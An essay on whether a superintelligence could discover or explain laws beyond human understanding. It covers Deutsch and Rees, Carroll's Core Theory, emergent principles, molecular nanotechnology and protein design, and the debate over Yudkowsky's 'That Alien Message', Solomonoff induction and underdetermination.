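Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has only finitely many possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind that has many more. This is plausible if full understanding means representing every detail. But people would not need to understand a superintelligence to learn a law of physics from it, just as they can learn Newton's law of gravity, which fits on one line, without understanding his far more complicated brain.

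Finally, he expects a barrier for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how much intelligence a concept requires. We can reasonably suppose that some ideas need more intelligence than others, but IQ scores cannot show whether any of them needs more than people have.

### Finite memory and added hardware

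Critics of Deutsch object that no real object is a universal Turing machine, because such a machine needs an endless tape. A brain is finite, so some theories must be too large for it to hold. Deutsch told Pinker that the same is true of his computer, which behaves exactly like a universal machine until it breaks down or runs out of memory. People can also make more memory when they need it. This is a good answer about storage, but people still have to take what they store on paper and bring it together in their heads, a little at a time.

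Another objection is that people cannot wipe their brains and start again, so they might be stuck with built-in ways of thinking, as Chomsky and Fodor suspected. Deutsch told Patel that the mind's software can be partly genetic, but that people can still change the software they are born with. Physicists have learned to work with curved space-time, whatever sense of space they were born with. This shows that people can get past some built-in ideas, though perhaps not all of them.

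Deutsch's argument allows people to add hardware to their brains if learning is not enough. The blog post summarised in *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that a radically augmented mind would be a different kind of intelligence, so it would not show that human intelligence is universal. The objection is fair, because someone who needed a new brain part to understand a theory would show that Rees was right about humans as they are now, even if Deutsch was right about what they could become.

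Deutsch's view of apes raises a further difficulty. When Patel asked about differences in human ability, Deutsch said that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect. He guesses that an ape's memory, though smaller than a human's, is large enough. But somebody would have to transfer the program from a human mind by making intricate changes to the ape's neurons. If Deutsch is right, a chimpanzee's brain could already run a physicist's thoughts, but teaching could not put them there.

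Humans might be in the same position with respect to a superintelligence. Their brains might be able to run its concepts but unable to learn them from anything it could say or show them. The comparison with chimpanzees would then hold even if human brains were universal computers. Deutsch's answer to Rees therefore requires that humans can come to understand any explanation through learning alone, and his only support for this is the conjecture that humans are universal explainers.

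He does offer some indirect support. He told Pinker that nobody in 1900 would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would help people generate electricity. A machine that could think only about what seemed relevant in 1900 would never have invented nuclear power, and would eventually have stopped making progress. If human thought were similarly restricted, science should eventually stop progressing too.

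Patel suggested that scientific progress might already be slowing down, since research productivity appears to have fallen over the last 50 years. Deutsch blames academic culture, and says that without it people could have invented quantum computers in the 1930s. It is hard to tell who is right. Even if good ideas are becoming harder to find, this would limit what people discover, not what they can understand. People have not hit a limit to their understanding so far, which is some evidence for Deutsch, but the machine in his example would also have done well for years before it needed uranium.

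### Differences between people

Patel objected that some people find physics much harder than others do. He cited a survey of adult literacy in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked how all humans could be universal explainers if these people could not learn to explain quantum computing.

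Deutsch accepts that brain damage can stop someone understanding things. But he thinks a problem affecting a quarter of the population must come from what people have learned and want to learn. He mentions a man whose brain is capable of learning Mandarin and who would like to speak it, but who will never want to enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. In his view, adults who cannot read a driving licence are in effect from a different culture, and would have to learn much of the culture around them before they could learn quantum computing.

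Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. This suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some trait that identical twins share, perhaps in their appearance, and that this treatment might affect their IQ. That is possible, but he could not say what the trait was. In the same interview, he rejected another idea because people could apply it to anything, and much the same objection could be made to this unknown trait.

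Deutsch does not really need this explanation. He already allows that brains differ in speed and memory, and genes could affect both without making any theory impossible to learn. Someone who learns physics ten times more slowly than a professor may never have time to learn much of it. To refute Deutsch, one would need to find people without brain damage who still could not understand a theory after years of full-time study with patient teachers, and apparently nobody has done that experiment.

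Critics also ask where the threshold is. If the ability to explain is all or nothing, then at some point a very small increase in intelligence must make someone able to understand everything, and it seems odd that nobody can find that point. Deutsch's defenders reply that computers can be universal even though some laptops are broken, and that a slow learner may still be a universal one. This answers the objection if everybody above the threshold can eventually learn the same things. But if many healthy people could never learn quantum mechanics, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the cleverest humans could learn everything.

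### Whether the alternative is supernatural

Deutsch's charge that Rees is appealing to the supernatural depends on what "explicable" means. If it means explicable to some possible mind, then a truth that only a larger mind can explain is still explicable and isn't supernatural. The tides, for example, have a natural cause that no chimpanzee could understand. If "explicable" means explicable to humans, then Rees does claim that part of the world is inexplicable, but only in the way that the tides are inexplicable to chimpanzees. Deutsch's conclusion follows only if humans can understand everything that any mind can explain, which is what he set out to show.

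Deutsch's complaint that appeals to incomprehensible truths are arbitrary is better. A physicist who said that only superior beings could understand dark matter would explain nothing, and could say the same about any other puzzle. Deutsch illustrated this to Patel with the theory that a robot had replaced him a minute earlier and was now reciting a prepared speech. Anyone can defend such a theory against every objection, so the lack of a refutation is no reason to believe it. But Rees is guessing how far one species' abilities extend, not using hidden truths to explain anything, and such a guess can be reasonable without being well supported.

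Like Boudry and colleagues, Deutsch puts the burden of proof on anyone who declares something impossible, but he does not hold himself to the same standard. He admits in the book that we can barely explain how people create explanations, so he cannot say why the process should have no limit.

He gives the proof that no procedure can decide every mathematical question as an example of a limit that people have good reason to accept. If a law of physics contained a function *f* that nobody could compute in general, he says, physicists would simply write *f*(*x*) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the law.

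## How much physics and chemistry remains to be discovered

Rees and Deutsch disagree about how far human understanding can go, but both expect science to have a great deal left to find. The American physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know all the fundamental laws that matter for rocks, chemicals, living cells and anything else people ordinarily encounter. He first made the case in a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), and set it out in detail in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). If he is right, a superintelligence might discover new fundamental laws, but they would make almost no difference to chemistry or biology.

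### What the Core Theory contains

Carroll takes the name Core Theory from the physicist Frank Wilczek, who argues for the name in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), partly because physicists use "Standard Model" in several senses. The Core Theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, the theory of gravity, in conditions where gravity is weak. The Standard Model describes particles of matter, such as electrons and the quarks inside protons and neutrons, along with electromagnetism, the two nuclear forces and the Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass. Gravity is weak enough for the Core Theory to apply throughout the solar system, but not near black holes or in the first moments of the universe.

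Everyday matter involves only a few of these ingredients. Most heavy particles decay almost instantly, and neutrinos pass through nearly everything. Apart from nuclear reactions, that leaves electrons and about 254 kinds of stable atomic nucleus, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity.

Carroll is confident because the Core Theory is an effective field theory, which is accurate up to some energy and ignores details that matter only above it. High energies correspond to short distances, because a probe cannot reveal anything smaller than its wavelength, and shorter wavelengths take more energy.

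Unknown physics at high energies could still have small effects at low ones. Physicists allow for these with extra terms in the equations. The size of the terms depends on *E*/Λ, where *E* is the energy of each particle involved and Λ is an energy up to which experiments have confirmed the theory. Carroll puts Λ at 10¹¹ electron volts, which particle accelerators have explored thoroughly. The bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of 3.6 electron volts, and few chemical processes involve much more than ten. For chemistry, therefore,

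*E*/Λ ≈ 10 / 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The largest extra terms should change a result by about one part in ten billion, and the others by far less.

Newton's law of gravity came with no estimate of where it would fail. It might have failed where gravity was very strong or very weak, or when objects moved very fast, and nobody could tell which without testing it. By contrast, physicists can work out in advance where an effective field theory should hold, provided that quantum mechanics and relativity are correct and that widely separated experiments do not affect each other.

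### Why a new particle or force should already have appeared

If an unknown particle, X, affects atoms, it must act on electrons or nuclei through some force, and that force would have a carrier particle, Y. If an electron and an X can deflect each other by exchanging a Y, then crossing symmetry, a rule of quantum field theory, implies that an electron and its antiparticle can also annihilate into a Y, which decays into an X and an anti-X. So if X can affect atoms, a powerful enough collider can make it.

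An unknown particle might leave no track in a detector, but physicists could still notice its effects. The Large Electron-Positron Collider at CERN produced millions of Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once. Every additional kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its life and increases the spread in its measured mass. The measured spread corresponded to 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and physicists already knew of three. This rules out an unknown particle with less than half the Z's mass that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the trillions that pass through a person every second, only about one in a lifetime affects an atom in the body.

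Colliders could have missed a much heavier particle, but it would have to be rare. If such particles together weighed more than the dark matter in the solar system, astronomers would have noticed their gravity. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, a litre of space could contain at most about three of them, compared with more than 10²⁵ molecules in a litre of water.

An unknown force might also come from particles that interact too weakly to be detected one at a time, as gravity presumably does. Experimenters have looked for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different composition. At distances of a millimetre or more, any new force must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. The limits are looser at shorter distances, because stray electrical forces interfere with the measurements. At a thousandth of a millimetre, a force a billion times stronger than gravity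 could have escaped notice, but it would still be 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism. Even at the distance between neighbouring atoms, a new force must be less than a millionth as strong as electromagnetism.

### What the argument leaves open

Carroll does not claim that physics is nearly finished. Nobody knows what dark matter or dark energy is, and together they account for about 95 per cent of the energy in the universe. Dark matter's gravity holds galaxies together, and dark energy makes the universe expand faster and faster. Physicists also lack a theory of quantum gravity that works inside black holes and at the Big Bang, and Carroll accepts that the final theory may be unlike anything they now expect. The unified theory, Rees's first candidate for a limit, therefore remains a possible one. Carroll's argument is compatible with a fundamental law that humans cannot conceive, but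 it implies that such a law would hardly affect everyday matter.

*Physics of Everyday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that leading thinkers could have made Carroll's claim at many times in history. The ancient Greeks, for example, probably thought they understood everyday physics. A reader adds that in 1874 the physicist Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck against a career in physics, saying that only a few holes remained to fill. Planck later started the quantum revolution. But physicists in 1874 could not explain why hot iron glows red, or how the Sun had shone for as long as geologists thought it had. Nobody now knows of an everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the Core Theory.

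The post also points out that everyday life changes, since people now use GPS receivers that depend on relativity. A new law could enter daily life in the same way, but only if engineers could use particles or forces that barely affect ordinary matter. Carroll says the last new particle to find a practical use was arguably the pion, discovered in 1947.

Another objection is that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings, as the physicist Don Page says in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020). Carroll admits that electrons, protons and neutrons might produce an unknown force when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe, and he knows of no careful search for such a force. However, it would break the rule that an object's field is the sum of the fields of its particles. Carroll reasonably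 asks anyone who proposes such a force to say exactly how the equations should change.

The philosopher Laura Ruetsche questions the theoretical part of the argument. Physicists have shown that many different theories look alike at low energies, but most of the theories they compare are quantum field theories, and the true theory may not be one. In a passage quoted in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), she warns that such results are less reassuring the narrower the range of theories compared. Carroll concedes that the general result is not rigorous and, borrowing the physicist Steven Weinberg's term, calls it a "folk theorem".

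*Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) adds that the framework does not guarantee that high and low energies stay separate, and that physicists have not resolved two severe apparent exceptions. The usual examples are the mass of the Higgs boson and the energy of empty space, both far smaller than simple estimates suggest. These puzzles weaken the theoretical reason to expect unknown effects to be tiny, but they do not change measurements such as that of the electron's magnetism, which agrees with the predicted strength to about one part in a trillion.

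### How older laws survive within newer ones

Some philosophers argue that because scientists have refuted every past theory, they will refute today's theories too. Butterfield (2026), in *Renormalisation and Realism*, thinks this argument only looks strong, because earlier scientists distinguished carefully between what they had established and what they were guessing. He agrees with the philosopher Wayne Myrvold that very little of what they considered firmly established has since been rejected. The ether is a difficult case for this view, because many nineteenth-century physicists were confident that light was a vibration in it. But engineers still use the equations that Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived from that assumption to calculate how much light a glass surface reflects.

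The old equations often survive as approximations. In relativity, an object with mass *m* and speed *v* has momentum

*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²) ≈ *mv* (1 + *v*²/2*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light and the second form holds at low speeds. Newton's momentum is just *mv*. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, *v*²/2*c*² is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³, so Newton's answer is wrong by less than one part in a trillion. For a particle at nine-tenths of the speed of light, it is less than half the true value. His law of gravity is similarly close for the planets. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, and the error in Newton's prediction takes about 8,400 years to reach one degree.

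A new theory can change the picture behind the equations much more than it changes the predictions. Einstein replaced Newton's attraction with curved space-time while keeping nearly all of Newton's results for the solar system. A superintelligence might similarly explain electrons in terms of something people could not conceive of. Its theory would still have to predict the carbon bond strengths that chemists measure, and people could keep doing chemistry with the theory they have.

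### Dirac's remark about chemistry

In 1929, a few years after the discovery of quantum mechanics, the British physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind much of physics and "the whole of chemistry" were completely known. The only difficulty, he said, was that the equations were much too complicated to solve.

Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, write down the equation that Dirac had in mind. In short form it is

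*iħ* ∂Ψ/∂*t* = *H*Ψ.

Here Ψ describes the state of all the electrons and nuclei in a piece of matter, and ∂Ψ/∂*t* is the rate at which it changes. *H*, the Hamiltonian, adds up the energies of the particles' motion, of the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and of the repulsion among electrons and among nuclei. The equation's only inputs are the masses and charges of the electron and the nuclei, and Planck's constant. Laughlin and Pines accept the equation, with light and perhaps gravity added, as a theory of everything for the human world. But the work of solving it grows so quickly with the number of particles that, in their view, it has revealed "exactly nothing about many things of great importance".

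### More is different

The American physicist Philip Anderson had explained why such an equation is not enough in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. In his view, each level of complexity has new properties, and understanding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws of the level below.

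One of Anderson's examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is negative and the hydrogen end positive. This puzzled him as a student, because his professor taught that nothing in an unchanging state can have its charge separated like this. He learned that the nitrogen atom passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, inverting the pyramid each time. The only unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse.

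Living things make sugar in only one of its two mirror-image forms. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is too large to turn into the other form by itself. It stays in one form even though the laws that govern it treat left and right alike, which physicists call broken symmetry. Anderson challenged his readers to predict the behaviour of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first picturing the molecule as a pyramid.

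Superconductivity is a more impressive example. Anderson says physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it 30 years before they did. They were missing the idea that electrons in a cold metal can form pairs, and that all the pairs can move as one. No term in the equation stands for a pair. Particle physicists later used the same mathematics. Laughlin and Pines describe the Higgs mechanism, by which particles acquire mass, as superconductivity with a few technical modifications.

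Anderson also imagined an intelligent creature made of gas, living on Jupiter, which might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium. So how strange an emergent principle seems depends partly on what a mind is used to. People have explained superfluid helium even though it is unfamiliar to them.

### Principles that do not depend on the details

Laughlin and Pines make a stronger claim than Anderson, based on measurements that come out exactly the same in imperfect samples. In the quantum Hall effect, a current flows through a very thin layer of cold semiconductor in a strong magnetic field, and a voltage appears across the layer at right angles to the current. Over certain ranges of the field, the voltage divided by the current is

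*h* / *ne*² ≈ 25,813 / *n* ohms,

where *h* is Planck's constant, *e* the electron's charge and *n* a whole number. Samples differ in shape and contain impurities, yet they give the same values. Laughlin and Pines argue that nobody could derive an exact result by approximately calculating what all the electrons do, so a higher organising principle must be responsible. They say the effect would remain even if the microscopic laws were different.

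Ball (2018), in *Making the world from topological order*, compares such properties to a hairy ball, which nobody can comb completely flat. At least two tufts remain, whatever the hair is like and however one combs it.

Laughlin and Pines overstate their case when they say that no deductive link to the microscopic equations exists. Physicists have explained both superconductivity and the quantum Hall effect by starting from electrons and adding assumptions suggested by experiments. Butterfield also sees no conflict between deducing a theory from a deeper one and treating it as a creative achievement in its own right. Laughlin and Pines are more convincing when they say that someone "locked in a room with the system Hamiltonian" could not discover the organising principles without experiments. This has been true of human physicists, but a superintelligence might think of electron pairs without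 hints from experiments.

Organising principles can also hide what lies beneath them. Measuring how sound travels through a crystal reveals little about its atoms, because sound behaves in much the same way in very different solids. Laughlin and Pines suspect that the Standard Model might similarly conceal a deeper theory. The insensitivity to detail that makes the Core Theory reliable for chemistry would then make the laws beneath it very hard to discover.

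Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, asks whether events at large scales always depend on events at smaller ones, even in principle. She argues that in quantum field theory the mathematics connecting the two usually works in both directions, so physicists need not treat the smallest scale as basic. She raises the possibility, without claiming to have shown it, that constraints at larger scales partly determine what happens at smaller ones. If they do, physicists may be wrong to look for new fundamental laws at ever shorter distances, but that would not be evidence that chemistry needs a new law.

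### What a new molecular principle could be

If Carroll is right, an undiscovered principle about molecules is very likely to be an emergent one that nobody has yet worked out from the known equations, rather than a fundamental law.

Laughlin, Pines and colleagues (2000), in *The Middle Way*, suggest looking for such principles at sizes between single atoms and visible objects, which is the scale of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many of these chains fold into a definite shape. Chains whose sequences seem almost unrelated can fold into the same shape, such as that of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. This may be because their energy falls as they fold, as a ball's does when it rolls down a funnel, so many different routes lead to the same shape. Laughlin and colleagues say nobody knows whether this is one case of a general principle.

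They also argued that computers could not work out a protein's structure and function from its sequence unless some principle made the calculations reliable. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since learned to predict the structures of most proteins from their sequences. By their reasoning, proteins must follow some regularity that the program exploits, but its success does not show what the regularity is or whether a person could state it briefly.

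Some regularities in living things may have no deeper principle behind them. Organisms build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, although the right-handed forms obey the same laws. This preference may have begun as an accident that later organisms inherited. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* uses this case to argue that the laws of physics do not determine everything about the matter that obeys them.

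In an essay quoted in *Science of the Whole* (2005), Robert Laughlin writes that some organising principles are known "but the vast majority are not". Nobody can count undiscovered principles, so this is a guess, but physicists keep finding unexpected behaviour in ordinary materials. In 1986, for example, they discovered copper-containing ceramics that superconduct at much higher temperatures than theory had led them to expect.

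A few sentences or equations are enough to state many of the emergent principles people have found, but these are only the ones they were able to find. Others might involve thousands of quantities at once, like the patterns Noah Smith expects in biology.

### New uses for known laws

A superintelligence could transform technology without discovering any new principle. According to Carroll, technology since 1947 has come from better ways of manipulating particles and forces that physicists already knew about. Even quantum computers rely on physical laws that are well over half a century old.

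*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that very small machines offer the most room for this kind of progress. Cells already contain such machines. The protein kinesin carries cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second, and ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day.

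The supplement gives two reasons why engineers might do much better than nature. One is that evolution changes organisms by small steps that each have to be useful, or at least not too harmful, so it rarely corrects an old design. In giraffes, for example, a nerve connecting the brain to the throat runs about 15 feet, down the neck and back up. The other is that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Weak forces suit evolution because a random change to a protein then often produces something slightly different that still works, but an engineer could choose stronger materials from the start.

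In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler analysed machines that would build things by moving reactive molecules into precise positions, a process he called mechanosynthesis. One of his designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in a molecule of haemoglobin. In 1998, Robert Freitas used similar ideas to design an artificial red blood cell a thousandth of a millimetre across. It would store oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. The supplement says this exact design might well fail, but argues that one workable design would be enough and offers a guess that a superintelligence could find one.

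### Smalley's objections and Drexler's reply

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that machines like Drexler's could never work. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of many atoms at once, so he reasoned that a machine would need a tiny finger to control each of them. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often cling to the finger instead of staying where the machine put it.

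Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes bring molecules together in the right positions without gripping every atom. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon crystals. He challenged Drexler to name any other chemistry he had in mind. He also wrote that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as desired, any more than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. Drexler answered that many reactions need no water, and that a machine could hold reactive molecules firmly enough to control where they met.

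Ribosomes show that Smalley's argument about fingers was too broad, because a molecular machine can do precise chemistry without them, but his request for specific reactions was fair. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back by mechanical contact alone, so mechanosynthesis is possible in at least one simple case. Moving one atom is still far from manufacturing products this way, and the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would become.

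The two men disagreed about which arrangements of atoms are stable and which reactions a machine can control. Neither thought the answers depended on an unknown law of nature, and in principle the known equations determine them.

### Designing new proteins

Scientists have made more progress with proteins than with diamond. The American biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature. In 2025, his laboratory and its collaborators reported small designed proteins that protected mice from lethal snake toxins. The laboratory also designed enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond in several steps, and the enzymes' structures closely matched the designs. The best were still slower than the fastest natural enzymes.

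Design has also become much more reliable. Researchers used to make thousands of candidates, hoping a few would stick to a chosen target. With BindCraft, a program that Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, between 10 and 100 per cent of the designs they tested worked, depending on the target.

These proteins do not overcome Smalley's objection, because they work in water and consist of the same soft material as natural ones. They could still be a step towards stronger machines. Living things already use proteins to make other materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin that stiffens wood. The supplement suggests that designed proteins could build the first tools for handling harder materials. If so, Drexler's machines might come from a series of improvements to biology that people could study one at a time.

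### Whether the inventions would look familiar

Known laws limit every inventor, however intelligent. For example, a heat engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and releases it at a lower temperature *T*₂ can turn at most

1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

of the heat into work, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one half, even for an engine that a superintelligence designed.

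On one view, a superintelligence's inventions would look familiar. It would still need power stations and supply networks, and would probably improve on ideas that people had at least considered. Chess provides some support for this view. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game in 2017 without studying any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves.

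People had studied chess for centuries before AlphaZero found new strategies in it, but they have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of atoms. The laws of physics limit what a machine can achieve much more than how it works inside. A ribosome obeys the same law of energy conservation as a steam engine, but an engineer in 1850 who saw one would not have recognised it as a factory. Biologists have since mapped the ribosome's structure almost atom by atom and worked out how it builds proteins, although no human designed it.

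## How far reasoning can go without new experiments

Biologists needed X-rays and electron microscopes, as well as good ideas, to map the ribosome. A more intelligent mind would need evidence too, but it might learn much more than people do from the evidence they already have. If so, it could discover new laws of physics without building new instruments.

### That Alien Message

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a bold version of this claim in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star a second. People treat the changes as a string of bits. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, they have 4,194,304 bits, about as much data as a small photograph. The pattern nearly repeats at regular intervals, as the rows of a picture would, so they arrange the bits in a grid of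 512 columns and 256 rows. To avoid fooling themselves, they show the first 32 rows to students who have not seen the rest, and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a view of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and it fits only the first theory. Much later, people realise that the senders are trying to teach them the word "rock". By then they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

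Yudkowsky concludes from the story that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from a single frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. A summary in LessWrong's rerun of the story makes a more modest claim, mentioning only something like Galileo's account of falling bodies.

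New data matters more in the story than its moral suggests. The best minds on Earth cannot choose between the two theories until the second grid arrives, and they have to make major changes to the one they chose after the third grid.

### Evidence measured in bits

Yudkowsky's claim depends on measuring evidence in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if both answers are equally likely. Picking out one of a million equally likely hypotheses takes about 20 bits, because each bit can rule out half of those that remain, and 2²⁰ is about a million. According to Yudkowsky, the true limit on what any mind can learn is that each additional bit eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability.

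Hypotheses do not all start out equally likely, however. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed ranking them by simplicity. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out the observations. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula for the starting probability of a string of data *x*:

*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. A law that takes 1,000 bits to write down therefore starts with a tiny weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but 1,000 bits of well-aimed evidence can make up for that. A megabyte of video contains eight million bits. If the equations of general relativity are short, a few frames would seem to have more than enough room for the evidence.

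*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a limit on how much worse a predictor of this kind can do than its rivals. The predictor loses −log₂ *p* bits when it gave probability *p* to what then happens, so a probability of 1/4 means a loss of two bits. Over a sequence of any length, its total loss exceeds that of any rival in the mixture by at most −log₂ *w* bits, where *w* is the weight it gave that rival at the start. A predictor that gave the true law a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would therefore lose at most 1,000 bits more in total than one that knew the law from the start.

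No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method in full, so a real superintelligence could only approximate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the underlying argument in 1963. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, someone could run it, write down whichever bit it gives the lower probability, and repeat. The program never learns to predict the resulting sequence, even though a computer can generate it, so no program can learn every pattern that a computer can generate.

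The ranking also depends on the programming language, since a hypothesis that is short in one may be long in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that these differences fade as data accumulate, but three frames may be too few for that. The guarantee covers predictions of what the camera will record next, so if two laws predict the same frames, the method can predict those frames perfectly without showing which law is true.

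### titotal's reply

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. If the apple turned slightly, points near its centre would move more than points near its edge, which would suggest a solid object in three dimensions. More frames would suggest that it was falling with constant acceleration. But after 20 frames, the twenty-first would add very little, because the earlier ones already predict it. A video can contain millions of bits and still provide almost no evidence about gravity.

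Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, and two falling apples seem to count against it, because they move downwards side by side and not towards each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is

*Gm*² / *r*² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

where *G* is the gravitational constant. Each apple accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, roughly ten times titotal's figure. Even so, in ten seconds it would move little more than a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between lead balls in 1798, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

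A superintelligence that saw only the apples could explain their fall in many ways besides Newton's. Perhaps the ground pulls on everything equally, or things just accelerate unless something stops them. The camera might also be on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object out of view was some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. titotal thinks that a preference for simplicity would count against that explanation.

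He had also asked his readers to look for clues to relativity in pictures of an apple and some grass. Both pictures turned out to be computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

### The precision a camera would need

titotal does not calculate how small the effect of relativity on a falling apple would be. Near a body of mass *M* and radius *R*, general relativity typically changes Newton's results by a fraction of about

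*GM* / *Rc*²,

where *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface this is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or slightly less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, it amounts to 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms. If a webcam's picture is a metre high and has 1,000 rows of pixels, the camera would have to locate the apple to within a millionth of a pixel. In three frames at 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest falls only about two centimetres, and the difference is much smaller than an atom.

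Even that precision would not be enough. A superintelligence that did not know the Earth's mass would treat the extra billionth as part of the ordinary strength of gravity. To tell the theories apart, it would have to detect that the apple's acceleration changed with speed and height in a way Newton's law does not predict. Over a one-metre fall, these changes are less than one part in a thousand trillion and would move the apple by less than the width of a proton. Physicists can detect relativistic effects this small with the best atomic clocks, which run measurably faster when raised by less than a metre. A webcam cannot record such small effects, so even a superintelligence could not find them in its pictures.

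The simplicity ranking makes the problem worse. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than a rule that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than that rule. Frames that the two theories predict equally well don't change that ratio, however many there are.

Yudkowsky could reply that he said only that the superintelligence would consider the theory. But Solomonoff's method considers every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives, so this would not be much of an achievement. A better defence is that all the apples fall at the same rate. In 1907, Einstein started on the path to general relativity by noticing that someone in a closed room could not tell gravity from the acceleration of the room (titotal's spaceship is such a room). A superintelligence might notice the same thing and go on to invent curved space-time,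 but the video would still not show that this theory was better than its rivals.

### Many theories for the same data

Suppose that a camera records an apple's height *y* at three times, *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. The formula for constant acceleration,

*y* = *y*₀ + *vt* − ½*gt*²,

contains three adjustable numbers, so it can fit any three heights exactly. The third frame therefore cannot test whether the acceleration is constant. Anyone can also add the term

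*k*(*t* − *t*₁)(*t* − *t*₂)(*t* − *t*₃),

which is zero at all three times, and get a different law for every value of *k*. A fourth frame would rule out most of these laws, but someone could then add a term that is zero at all four times. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Scientists deal with it partly by preferring simple laws, and so would set *k* to zero. This is usually good advice, but general relativity adds terms to Newton's theory that were too small for Newton to detect, and those terms are real.

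Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes a program that ranks short formulas in much the way Solomonoff proposed. It generates every formula up to a certain length from a chosen set of operations, fits each one to the data and calculates

*L*(*D*) = *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*).

The first term on the right is the information needed to state the formula, and the second is the information needed to correct its errors. The program chooses the formula with the lowest total. In a test with 100,000 exact data points, it identified the bell curve that had generated them. Of five leading programs that did not search exhaustively, four missed the curve and the fifth found only a needlessly complicated version of it. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a better search can find laws in data that others have already examined.

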